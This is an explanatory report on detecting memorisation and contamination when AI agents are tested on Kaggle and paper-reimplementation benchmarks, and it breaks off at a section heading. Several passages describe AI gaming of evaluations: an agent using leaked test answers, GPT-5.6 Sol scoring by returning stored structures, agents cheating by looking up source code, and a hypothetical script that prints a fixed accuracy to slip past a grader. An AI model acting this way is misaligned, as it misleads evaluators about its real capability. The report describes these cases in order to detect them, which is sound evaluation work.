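| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
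| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. In October 2024, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts, GPT-4o in 8.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%. All four ran inside AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution.

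The best score has since risen about fourfold. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report medals in 70.7% of attempts with 24 hours per task and 76.0% with 48 hours. The official leaderboard of Chan and colleagues lists a higher score of 77.8% from February 2026, but that agent's developers noted that it used leaked test answers. The best leaderboard score without such a note is 61.3%. These figures are only roughly comparable because teams submit to the leaderboard under different run conditions (*Praxist*, 2026).

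The leaks are faults in the data, so an agent can exploit them without remembering anything. For example, entrants in one competition predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data reveals the outcome. But recall can help an agent find a leak. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests agents on a different set of Kaggle competitions, notes that models' training data may include forum discussions about leaks.

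### How the familiarity test works

The familiarity of a document with T tokens is the average probability that the model gives to each token, given all the tokens before it:

familiarity = (1/T) × Σ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Chan and colleagues used this measure in five steps:

1. For each competition, they collected the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners explaining their approach.
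2. They gave GPT-4o's base model (the model as it was before training to follow instructions) the beginning of a document and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next. To save time, they did this at no more than 1,000 random places per document and took the average. A token outside the model's ten most likely choices counted as zero.
3. They averaged the six documents to get one familiarity value per competition.
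4. They put the agent's scores on a common scale, where 0 is the score of the sample submission that comes with the competition and 1 is the score needed for gold. An attempt with no valid submission counted as 0.
5. They calculated the correlation between familiarity and the scaled score across competitions.

Suppose a winner's post contains the words "average the five folds". If the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, their familiarity is 0.6. If the model had memorised the sentence, the probabilities might be 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, for a familiarity of 0.95. Suppose also that the six documents for this competition have familiarities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.50, which average 0.50.

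If the sample submission gets 50% accuracy, gold requires 90% and the agent gets 80%, the scaled score is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75. The same formula works when a lower number is better. With an error of 2.0 for the sample submission, 0.5 for gold and 1.1 for the agent, the scaled score is 0.6.

The first competition is one point on a graph, with a familiarity of 0.50 and a score of 0.75. Suppose three others have familiarities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. If their scores are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85, the four points lie on a rising straight line and the correlation is 1, as we would expect if recall alone determined the scores. If their scores are instead 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50, the correlation is 0.

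On the real data, Chan and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its performance there.

### How large a correlation the test could miss

With 75 competitions, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.2, a test on this many competitions would detect it only about 40% of the time.

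A correlation of 0.2 is also about what one might expect if recall mattered a fair amount, because familiarity is an imperfect measure of what the model has stored. Suppose familiarity correlates at 0.5 with the useful knowledge the model has stored about a competition, and that knowledge correlates at 0.4 with the score. If familiarity is related to the score only through that knowledge, the correlation between familiarity and the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

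An evaluator who uses this test on papers faces the same problem, usually with fewer tasks. PaperBench has 20 papers and RECLAIM has 100.

| Number of tasks | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

An evaluator would need about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. PaperBench is far smaller, so finding no correlation on a benchmark of its size provides almost no evidence about recall.

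### What else affects familiarity and scores

Familiarity also depends on how predictable the text is, which adding more competitions would not fix. Kaggle pages are full of stock phrases, such as "All deadlines are at 11:59 PM UTC on the corresponding day". A model trained on a few hundred Kaggle pages will give most of those words a high probability on a page it has never seen. A competition page with many stock phrases therefore looks familiar, while a winner's post with unusual ideas and an informal style looks unfamiliar even if the model was trained on it.

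The average can also hide memorisation of a short but important passage. Suppose a post has 1,000 tokens and describes the winning trick in 20 of them. If the model has memorised that passage, it might give those tokens an average probability of 1.0 instead of 0.3. This would raise the post's familiarity by only 0.014, and the average over all six documents by about 0.002. Knowing that passage could be enough to win a medal, but the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences in writing style.

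Popular competitions, which the model has probably seen more discussion of, may also be harder to do well in because they attract more teams. Gold requires a place in the top 10% when there are 60 teams, but in the top 14, or 0.7%, when there are 2,000. Since the scaled score uses the gold threshold, the same quality of work could earn a lower score in the more popular competition. That would lower the correlation and could cancel out a real benefit from recall. The bias could also go the other way if popular competitions involve standard problems that any competent agent can solve.

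Chan and colleagues' agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Recall could produce this pattern, because people have had more time to write about the older competitions. But the later competitions are also often more difficult, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

In 2024, the agent may have been too weak to use what its model remembered. Only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts with AIDE produced a valid submission, and the rest scored 0 however much the model knew. Many of the differences between competitions must therefore reflect whether the agent finished. Remembering a winner's advice to combine ten large models is of little use to an agent that runs out of memory while training the first. An agent that can carry out such a plan would gain more from remembering it, so we can't use the GPT-4o result to predict what would happen with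 an agent that wins medals in 70% of its attempts.

### Rewriting the task descriptions

In their second experiment, Chan and colleagues changed the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand to hide where the tasks came from, then ran the agent again. If the agent had been matching familiar competitions to stored solutions, its score should have dropped. This approach compares each competition with itself, so differences in difficulty between popular and obscure competitions don't affect the comparison.

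They removed the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. In one competition, the task is to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. The original page names the research group and the four universities behind the competition, explains the chemistry, and lists the deadlines and prizes. The new version starts with one sentence about what to predict, then gives the scoring rule and describes the files.

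| Task descriptions | Attempts that won a medal (± standard error) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 8.5 ± 0.6% |
| Rewritten | 8.4 ± 1.0% |

The rates are almost identical, but the uncertainty is large compared with the rates. If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 2.4 points to a rise of about 2.2. A drop of 2.4 points would mean the agent lost over a quarter of its medals when it could no longer recognise the competitions.

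Running the agent more often would narrow this range. Judging by the standard errors, an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of one point would require about 150 runs of the whole benchmark with each set of descriptions. At up to 1,800 GPU hours per run, that comes to more than half a million GPU hours.

The experiment would be more informative with a current agent. In an unmarked leaderboard entry from February 2026, the agent MLEvolve has a medal rate of 61.3%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the rewritten descriptions gave a similar standard error, the 95% interval for the measured difference would be about ±3.7 points, or only 6% of the agent's medals. However, a standard error based on a few runs is itself uncertain.

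Evaluators can also get more information from each run by comparing percentiles on the human leaderboard instead of medals. *MLE-World* (2026) describes an extreme case, a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 there beats 87.7% of the human entries but wins no medal. Recall could raise an agent's scores in many competitions without changing its medal rate, if none of those scores crossed a medal threshold.

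A bigger problem is that the agent may still have recognised the rewritten tasks. The new description of the chemistry competition keeps the original file and column names, including the unusual "scalar_coupling_constant". Anyone who had read the winners' code would recognise the competition from that name alone, and a model might too. The data were also unchanged. The experiment therefore shows at most that the agent didn't depend on the competition's name and background text.

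An evaluator could also rename the files and columns to make recognition harder. To check whether this worked, the evaluator could ask the agent at the end of the run to name the competition, as Alizadeh and colleagues did with social science papers. If the agent can name most of the competitions, similar scores before and after the rewriting are weak evidence about whether it relied on recall.

Rewriting can also change the task's difficulty. The shorter version leaves out the explanation of the chemistry, which might help an agent choose better features, but it also removes text that could be distracting. The score might therefore drop for reasons unrelated to recall, or the shorter text could improve the score and hide the loss of a remembered solution.

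### Memorised data and newer models

Older models have certainly memorized some Kaggle material. GPT-4's base model could continue the Titanic passenger data, as described earlier, and *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) measured how much of it the finished models had memorized. GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 Titanic rows correctly and GPT-3.5 completed 194. Neither model completed any rows of Spaceship Titanic, a newer data set about invented passengers.

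This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4o on MLE-bench. Titanic is one of the most widely copied data sets on the internet and isn't among MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Many of these involve thousands of images or recordings, which a language model is unlikely to memorise. Still, Titanic shows that a model can store the answers to a competition as well as the discussion of them.

Chan and colleagues say their results offer "no guarantees about future models" and suggest adding new competitions regularly. In their ICLR 2025 slides, they described contamination as something they hadn't been able to show, "but still a worry".

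Evidence from other benchmarks supports their caution. OpenAI found that exposure in training helped models on SWE-bench Verified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much exposure can differ between models. In its test, four public base models received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing after they had answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer without having been given either. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this happened for 9.1% of the items with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 96.3% with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, so a result for one model, even a recent one, can't be assumed to hold for another.

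Developers also deliberately train models on Kaggle competitions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a program that searched Kaggle for competitions, which its developers turned into practice tasks to produce training examples. *MLExpert* (2026) trains a model on records of other agents solving Kaggle tasks, but excludes any task that overlaps with MLE-bench. A model trained this way can become much better at Kaggle competitions without storing anything about the 75 in MLE-bench. A familiarity test on the winners' posts would not measure that improvement.

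Studies of newer agents on Kaggle tasks have mostly used other checks:

- *MLE-STAR* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare its agent's final solutions for seven competitions with 25 popular discussion posts. The model judged all the solutions to be sufficiently different. However, an agent could combine remembered ideas from several posts and still pass this check.
- *TML-Bench* (2026) avoids the question by using only competitions that began after the tested models' stated cutoffs, the earliest in late October 2025.
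- *AgentGA* doesn't try to remove contamination, but compares different agent programs running the same model, so that all of them start with the same stored knowledge. The comparison is fairer, though one program may still be better than another at getting the model to use that knowledge.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, checked for recall on 30 MLE-bench competitions with 2026 models, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. They compared the agent's code with public solutions and also looked at how much the agent gained by working interactively. They reason that a model that had memorised the solution should do almost as well by writing a program in one reply as by exploring the data and testing its code, but the interactive agents did much better.

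This is good evidence that the models weren't simply writing out finished solutions. It is weaker evidence that they weren't relying on remembered strategies, because an agent that recalls the winner's approach still has to adapt it to the data, fix errors and choose settings, and running code makes all of these easier. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets the best of several interactive attempts against a single attempt without interaction.

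Another option is to compare tasks that have public solutions with tasks that don't. *AICrypto* (2025) did this for 150 security puzzles, 85 of which had official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85, so the study found no sign that the published solutions had helped. But the lower success rates also suggest that those puzzles were harder, in which case recall could have helped even though the models still did worse on them.

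### Why outsiders often can't repeat the test

The familiarity test requires the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text it didn't write. Chan and colleagues work at OpenAI and could use GPT-4o's base model. According to *Familiarity experiment*, the instructions that accompany their code, even they needed an older version of OpenAI's programming interface, because the newer one didn't support base models.

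Outsiders usually have access only to the finished model, and the companies often don't provide its token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the GPT-5 series error message that these probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A post in another discussion there, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models*, traces the restriction to o1-preview in 2024. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These are mostly users' reports and the rules may change, so an evaluator should check the current interface before planning a test that needs token probabilities.

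Even a company that returns probabilities may do so only for the tokens the model writes and a few alternatives. For each place tested in a document, the evaluator then has to send the text up to that point, ask for one more token and check whether the correct one is on the list. With 1,000 places per document, six documents per competition and 75 competitions, that takes up to 450,000 requests.

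The data are becoming harder to get too. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that Kaggle has permanently closed two of MLE-bench's competitions and that their official downloads are no longer available. Anyone who didn't save a copy can't run the full benchmark.

### Running the test on an open model

Outsiders can still run the familiarity test on models whose weights are public, because they can calculate the probability of any token themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lists four recent base models with public weights. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, belongs to the same family as the DeepSeek V4 models that Brilliantov and colleagues used as agents. An evaluator could use the base model to measure familiarity and compare the results with the scores of the corresponding finished model, as Chan and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

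To reduce the effect of predictable text, the evaluator can also measure familiarity with an older model, whose training ended before the competition or paper appeared, and subtract it from the new model's value. Suppose a page of stock phrases has a familiarity of 0.85 with both models, while a winner's post has 0.70 with the new model and 0.45 with the old one. The page has the higher familiarity with the new model, but the difference between the models is 0 for the page and 0.25 for the post, which correctly identifies the post as the text the new model is more likely to have seen in training. Part of that difference may arise because the new model predicts text better in general. The evaluator can estimate this part by measuring the same difference on texts too new for either model to have seen.

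For a reimplementation test, familiarity should be measured on the authors' code, because the agent gets the paper anyway. Individual tokens are also worth checking, since a high average may only mean that the code is conventional. In the repository for Late Pruning, for example, the line that sets how often the program re-ranks its examples might be "rerank_every = 730". A model that wasn't trained on the code should find 730 no more likely than hundreds of other numbers. If it gives 730 a probability of 0.6, and nothing earlier in the file reveals the number, it has almost certainly memorized that detail. In a file of 1,000 tokens, this would raise the average familiarity by less than 0.001.

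## Looking for recalled details in transcripts and code

Familiarity is an estimate of what a model has stored, but an agent may never use that knowledge. After a run, the evaluator can look for signs that the agent used it. One check uses a language model to search the transcript for details of the original work that the supplied material doesn't contain. The other compares the agent's code with the authors' code.

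### Screening the transcript

The judge (the model reading the transcript) has to pick out details like Late Pruning's 730 steps and ignore choices that any expert might make.

OpenAI found a real case of recall in GPT-5.2's reasoning on SWE-bench Verified. One task concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites, and its hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 noted that such a parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1.

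In ReproBAIT, Muthupandiyan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether each attempt showed clear evidence of recall, suggestive evidence or none. A "clear" label required several accurate, non-obvious details. They instructed the judge to ignore mentions of the tool's or paper's name and anything the agent could have found in the supplied paper or data.

Counting details is a rough rule, because some are much harder to guess than others. If half of experts would switch dropout off when ranking the examples, and half would leave out a tenth of them, an agent has a one in four chance of guessing both correctly. The number 730 is far stronger evidence by itself. Before the run, an evaluator could list the undocumented details in the authors' code and estimate how likely someone working only from the paper would be to choose each one. With this list, the judge also wouldn't have to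 rely on its own memory of the code.

Another option is to ask the agent afterwards where a detail came from. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked agents to explain insecure code they had written. In 76.5% of cases, the agents attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in the project. An evaluator can check an answer like that by opening the file, but an agent's claim that it remembered a detail can't be checked this way. An agent that recalled something also may not be able to tell that it did.

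An agent can also type out recalled code without commenting on it. A judge could miss this in a long transcript, which is one reason to compare the code directly.

### Two measures of shared code

For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a program that helps teachers find plagiarism in students' code (*Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, 2024). Dolos splits a program into tokens, ignoring the names of variables and functions, and fingerprints stretches of 23 consecutive tokens. It then calculates the share of fingerprints that two files have in common.

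Chan and colleagues compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks (documents that mix code with explanations and results) for the same Kaggle competition. Any submission more than 60% similar to one of these notebooks would have gone to a human reviewer, but none were that similar.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues measured code overlap differently. They calculated the share of all tokens in the agent's final workspace that fall inside stretches of at least 25 consecutive tokens exactly matching the original code.

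Suppose the agent's program for Late Pruning and the authors' program each have 2,000 tokens and share three separate stretches of 110, 30 and 20 tokens, in which the names also match.

- By the ReproBAIT measure, the first two stretches count and the third is too short. The overlap is 140 / 2,000, or 7%.
- For Dolos, a stretch of 110 tokens contains 88 overlapping stretches of 23, and a stretch of 30 contains 8. A stretch of 20 contains none. If Dolos fingerprints every possible stretch, the programs share 96 of their 1,978 fingerprints each, or about 5%.

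If the agent had used different variable names throughout, the ReproBAIT measure could have fallen to zero while the Dolos score stayed the same. Changing the code's structure every few lines would have made both measures ineffective.

The 110-token stretch might contain everything that makes Late Pruning work, including the re-ranking every 730 steps, and both scores would still be far below 60%. To reach that threshold, the agent would have to reproduce more than half of the program. The threshold makes sense for a student who hands in someone else's homework, and it would catch an agent that wrote out a whole notebook from memory, but an agent that recalled only the important part would easily stay below it.

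The MLE-bench result is therefore good evidence that the winning agents weren't reproducing any of those notebooks wholesale. They may still have recalled something, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reused high-level strategies are hard to detect.

### ReproBAIT's 72 attempts

The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, released ReproBAIT in October 2026. Four models each tried to rebuild the three tools, making three attempts per tool from the abstract alone and three from the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts. Each attempt had up to 12 hours on one GPU, under the network restrictions described earlier.

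The models had different opportunities to memorise the three tools' code. ProteinMPNN is the oldest, and people have copied and reimplemented it the most. RFdiffusion3 is newer. The third tool is closed, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues leave it unnamed for commercial reasons.

| Tool | First published | Public code | Attempts flagged | Clear | Suggestive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProteinMPNN | October 2022 | Yes | 17 of 24 | 7 | 10 |
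| RFdiffusion3 | September 2025 | Yes | 4 of 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Closed tool | Withheld | No | 3 of 24 | 0 | 3 |

The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the released tool's on the same measure, so an agent can score above 100%. The next table gives the averages for ProteinMPNN.

| Model | Supplied text | Score | Clear / suggestive / none | Code overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
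| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 101.0% | 2 / 1 / 0 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full paper | 109.5% | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 82.1% | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full paper | 90.5% | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 87.1% | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Full paper | 92.0% | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 67.9% | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Full paper | 76.7% | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0.2% |

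On RFdiffusion3, average code overlap never exceeded 0.3%. No attempt clearly succeeded, because GPT-5.6 Sol got its high scores by returning stored structures. On the closed tool, every model's average score was between 99% and 102%. The agents could therefore match a tool whose code they can't have memorised, though the measure leaves little room to score above 100%.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues find moderate evidence that models had memorised ProteinMPNN, and little evidence that they had memorised the other two tools. The flags support this conclusion because they are concentrated where the models had the most to memorise.

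### How many flags are false alarms

The closed tool gives a rough estimate of the judge's false alarm rate. No model can have memorised its code, but the judge still flagged 3 of 24 attempts, or 12.5%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 31%. At 12.5%, we would expect three false alarms among the ProteinMPNN attempts. Even at 31%, we would expect seven or eight, well short of the 17 the judge flagged.

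Qwen3.8-2.4T accounted for all three flags on the closed tool and all four on RFdiffusion3. For the other three models, the judge flagged 12 of 18 attempts on ProteinMPNN and none of the 36 on the other two tools. If false alarms were equally likely on every tool, they could hardly explain that difference.

False alarms may not be equally likely for the two tools. ProteinMPNN is well known enough that the judge has probably memorised parts of it too, so it could notice coincidental matches. The judge has no original code to compare against for the closed tool, so the false-alarm rate on ProteinMPNN could be higher than 12.5%. Some flags on the closed tool may also be correct, because its paper is public and a model may have memorised details from it or from online discussions.

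The supplied paper may also cause false alarms. The judge flagged all three of Qwen's full-paper attempts on the closed tool and none of its abstract-only attempts. It may have mistaken details from the paper for recalled ones, despite its instructions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suspect something similar across the whole benchmark, where the judge flagged 14 of 36 attempts with the paper and 10 of 36 without. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the judge flagged all three of Qwen's abstract-only attempts on RFdiffusion3, which goes against the pattern.

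Flags on abstract-only attempts are more convincing because the model was given less material that could be mistaken for recall. On ProteinMPNN, the judge flagged 7 of these 12 attempts, three of them as clear cases. However, the prompt also gave the paper's title and first author, which would have helped a model recall the paper. An evaluator who wants to reduce recall, rather than make it easier to observe, should leave both out.

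A single judge's verdict on any one attempt is also weak evidence. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs without seeing the source code. In one experiment the agents had internet access, and nine judges read each transcript to see whether the agent had cheated, mostly by looking up the source. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. They are unlikely to agree more often about recall, because a lookup leaves a command or an address in the transcript, while recall may leave only a suspiciously specific number.

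The judge can also miss recall. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is weaker than the agents it judged and had to read very long transcripts. They argue that the agents had no incentive to hide what they knew. That seems plausible, but the agents had instructions to build the tool from scratch, so an agent might not mention that a design came from memory.

An evaluator can estimate how often the judge misses recalled details and how often it raises false alarms by planting known cases, as with the log checker in MLE-bench. In some runs, the agent would get a note containing undocumented details from the authors' code, and the judge would read the transcript with the note removed. The share of these runs that the judge flags estimates its detection rate. In other runs, the agent would rebuild a tool that nobody has published, so any flag would be a false alarm.

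### Where matching code comes from

Code can match the original without any recall. The usual three lines for updating a model in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, come to 17 tokens, counting the line breaks between them. One or two more conventional lines could bring the match to 25 tokens. In ReproBAIT, the data for ProteinMPNN also had the original folder layout and file format, so any program that reads those files may look a little like the original code.

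GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-2.4T worked from the same abstract and files as Claude Opus 5, but their overlap was 0.0%. Kimi K3's was 0.1%. Conventional code and the data format therefore don't produce much overlap by themselves. Opus's overlap was 6.3%, which in a workspace of 10,000 tokens would be 630 tokens in long exact matches. Opus may have chosen a design closer to the original, which would make chance matches more likely, but recall is the simpler explanation.

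The average doesn't show how this overlap varied between attempts. Muthupandiyan and colleagues averaged at most three attempts, leaving out any without a measurement. One attempt with an overlap of nearly 19% and two with none would give the same average as three attempts at 6.3%.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used a more direct control for chance matches. They gave an open model the beginning of a function from its training data and let it write the rest, then gave the same prompt to an earlier version that hadn't trained on that data. On one set of Python functions, the later version reproduced 1.6% nearly word for word and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%, so most of the matches would have appeared without the extra training. The earlier version may have seen near-identical code elsewhere, so it isn't a perfect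 control.

Most evaluators lack access to an earlier version of the same model, but they can collect several programs that people or other models wrote for the same task without seeing the original code. They can then compare these programs, as well as the agent's, with the original. Programs for other tasks are a poor substitute, because programs for the same task tend to share libraries, names and settings even without copying.

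A detail can look distinctive simply because the judge has never seen another program for the same task. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) showed this with six open-source Python projects in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They asked agents to rewrite each project with a new structure while the original code was in the workspace. The rewrites kept 44.5% of the original's distinctive details, such as unusual strings, numbers and library calls. Programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks, without copying, shared even more of those details (49.7%). These controls are imperfect because the researcher had read the originals beforehand and wrote only one program per project.

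### Recall that leaves no matching code

Low overlap is weak evidence that an agent recalled nothing, because an agent can express a remembered method in new code. In the experiment by Moumoula and colleagues, 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25% on a measure similar to Dolos, even though the agents could see the original code. Of those, 22 scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest score between unrelated projects.

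Those agents were instructed to restructure the code, but agents in replication tests usually aren't. In one project where agents were instructed to keep the same file layout, the median similarity was 64%. An agent that recalls the original code and has no reason to restructure it might produce code that resembles the original more closely than these rewrites did.

Similarity also varies a lot between attempts. Moumoula and colleagues ran the same agent three times on one project with the same prompt and got similarity scores of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. An evaluator who had run only the second attempt would have seen no sign of copying.

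Meeus and colleagues found the same problem with code that models had memorised. They ran each generated function and its original on about ten inputs, and counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the outputs matched. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that this test identified. In one example, a model completely restructured the code but reproduced its hard-coded values for particular cities. The version of the model that hadn't trained on the function produced unrelated logic.

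High text overlap also doesn't prove that the agent recalled the original's logic. Of the functions with similar text, 66.9% didn't behave like the original, because they shared things like standard code and comments but not the logic.

A test of behaviour can help detect recall when the original code does something arbitrary or wrong that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose the original code for Late Pruning accidentally skips the last batch of examples in every pass. An agent working from the paper would have no reason to do the same. If its program also skips that batch, the agent has probably recalled the code, even if no stretch of text matches. A correct reimplementation should otherwise behave like the original, so a test of behaviour can't simply replace the text comparison.

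A language model can help find such similarities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge of equivalent behaviour that Meeus and colleagues tested. It identified 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, but with a different prompt it found only 37% at the same false-alarm rate. Screening a transcript for recall is a different task from comparing two functions, but the result is a good reason to test the prompt before relying on the model's labels.

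### Whether recall raised the score

Even a perfect detector of recall couldn't show how much the recalled material helped. For ProteinMPNN, the evidence points in different directions.

Working only from the abstract, Claude Opus 5 matched the released tool and had the highest overlap, as we would expect if recall helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19 points lower, with no flags and no overlap. But its attempts on ProteinMPNN were also shorter, averaging about three hours compared with seven to eight for the other models, judging by the published GPU costs. A shorter attempt leaves less time to train the tool, and a shorter transcript gives the judge less to flag. The models may also differ in skill, so we can't treat the 19-point gap as a measure of how much recall helped.

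Claude Opus 5's attempts with the full paper suggest that recalled code wasn't the main reason for its success. Its average score rose to 109.5% while its overlap fell to 1.6%. The judge found no evidence of recall in one of these three attempts, and that attempt still beat the released tool on this measure, since the lowest of the three scores was 106.7%.

Opus's overlap may have dropped because it had the paper and needed its memory less. The instructions may also have contributed, since only the full-paper version told the agent not to copy source code from external repositories and that the architecture had to be its own work. But Kimi K3's overlap rose from 0.1% to 2.7% under those instructions, so with three attempts per condition, the changes may also be noise.

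Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the released training code for ProteinMPNN under the same 12-hour limit, and it reached 89%. An agent that had memorised the whole repository and ran it unchanged would score about the same. All six of Claude Opus 5's attempts scored at least 99%, so Opus must have done something the original code doesn't do. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think the agents optimised more heavily for this score. Recall could still have helped by giving Opus a working design early, which would have left more time to improve it.

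Flagged attempts don't always score well. The judge flagged five of Qwen3.8-2.4T's six attempts on ProteinMPNN, as many as for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but Qwen had the lowest scores. Perhaps Qwen recalled a few details and couldn't build a good tool around them, or perhaps many of its flags were false alarms. In either case, removing every flagged attempt from an agent's results would be a poor way to correct for recall.

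One way to measure the effect is to make recall less useful. Yang and colleagues required agents to write their program in a different programming language from the original, so that they couldn't reproduce its code directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The Claude models might have done worse because recall helped them less, but changing the language also changes how hard the task is. An agent can still translate an algorithm it remembers into the new language.

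The evaluator can instead change the recalled details one at a time and rerun the agent's program. If changing 730 to 500 in Late Pruning leaves the accuracy at 74.8%, the number was good evidence of recall but didn't help the agent. If switching dropout back on lowers the accuracy to 73%, that detail accounts for 1.8 points. Recall may have contributed less than that, because the agent might have found the setting by experiment. It may also have contributed more, because rerunning the finished program doesn't measure the time the agent saved by knowing where to start.

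## Checking that the reported numbers came from a computation

Signs of recall in an agent's code don't show whether that code produced the number the agent reports. An agent that reports 74.8% for Late Pruning may have measured it, copied it from the paper, found it in a results file in the repository, or remembered it. A provenance audit traces each reported number to the computation that produced it. The evaluator doesn't need to know where an unmeasured number came from, so the audit works even when nobody can tell what the model has memorized.

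### Running the submission again

PaperBench credits a result only if it appears when Starace and colleagues run the agent's script on a fresh machine, even if the agent already obtained it during its own run. The script can run for up to 12 hours, and the machine logs everything the script prints.

For Late Pruning, the three kinds of rubric item might look like this:

- **Code:** The program leaves out the tenth of the examples with the largest error from the second pass onwards.
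- **Execution:** The script trained the model with and without this step and recorded both accuracies.
- **Result:** Leaving the examples out from the second pass raises accuracy, and leaving them out from the start lowers it.

The judge sees different files for each kind.

| | Code items | Execution items | Result items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
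| The script that runs everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the re-run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files the re-run created or changed | No | No | Yes |

Of the 8,316 items, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and only 566 results, but the items are weighted, so these counts don't directly give shares of the score. A submission without the script gets zero on every execution and result item.

For a result item, the grading program picks out files that could contain a table of numbers and keeps only those changed after the re-run began. If the agent typed a results table by hand, or left one over from an earlier attempt, the judge doesn't see it. However, the judge sees the agent's README file for every item, so it has to ignore any results the agent wrote there.

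This test is hard. On three papers, the best human attempts scored 72.4% on code items, 20.4% on execution items and 8.9% on result items. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that many didn't run the full experiments.

### A constant that the script prints

Re-running the script shows that it produced the output, but not that the output depends on an experiment. Suppose the script for Late Pruning starts a program called train.py, whose last line prints "accuracy: 74.8" regardless of what the program did before. The number would appear in the log of the re-run and look like a fresh result. The judge of the result item can't see train.py and would probably pass the result. A program could also copy an old results file under a new name, which would give the copy a new date. The judge could see either trick if it were in the main script.

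The judge of the execution items does see the source code, and may notice the constant. But it grades every item separately, so a submission can fail the execution item and still pass the result item. Starace and colleagues note that their rubrics don't record exactly which items depend on which, and suggest adding these dependencies. An evaluator could then count a result only if the corresponding execution item passes.

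They also say they can't rule out loopholes in the grading. This loophole can't have mattered much in 2025, because no agent configuration scored above 1.4% on result items. It could matter more for agents that regularly get results.

An evaluator can easily test whether a script just prints a constant. Changing the random seed should slightly change the accuracy from a real training run, but a printed constant stays at 74.8%. Shuffling the answers to the test questions should lower a measured accuracy to about the level of guessing. The evaluator can also check the running time, because a script that prints 74.8% after three seconds hasn't trained a language model.

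### Tracing a number back to its run

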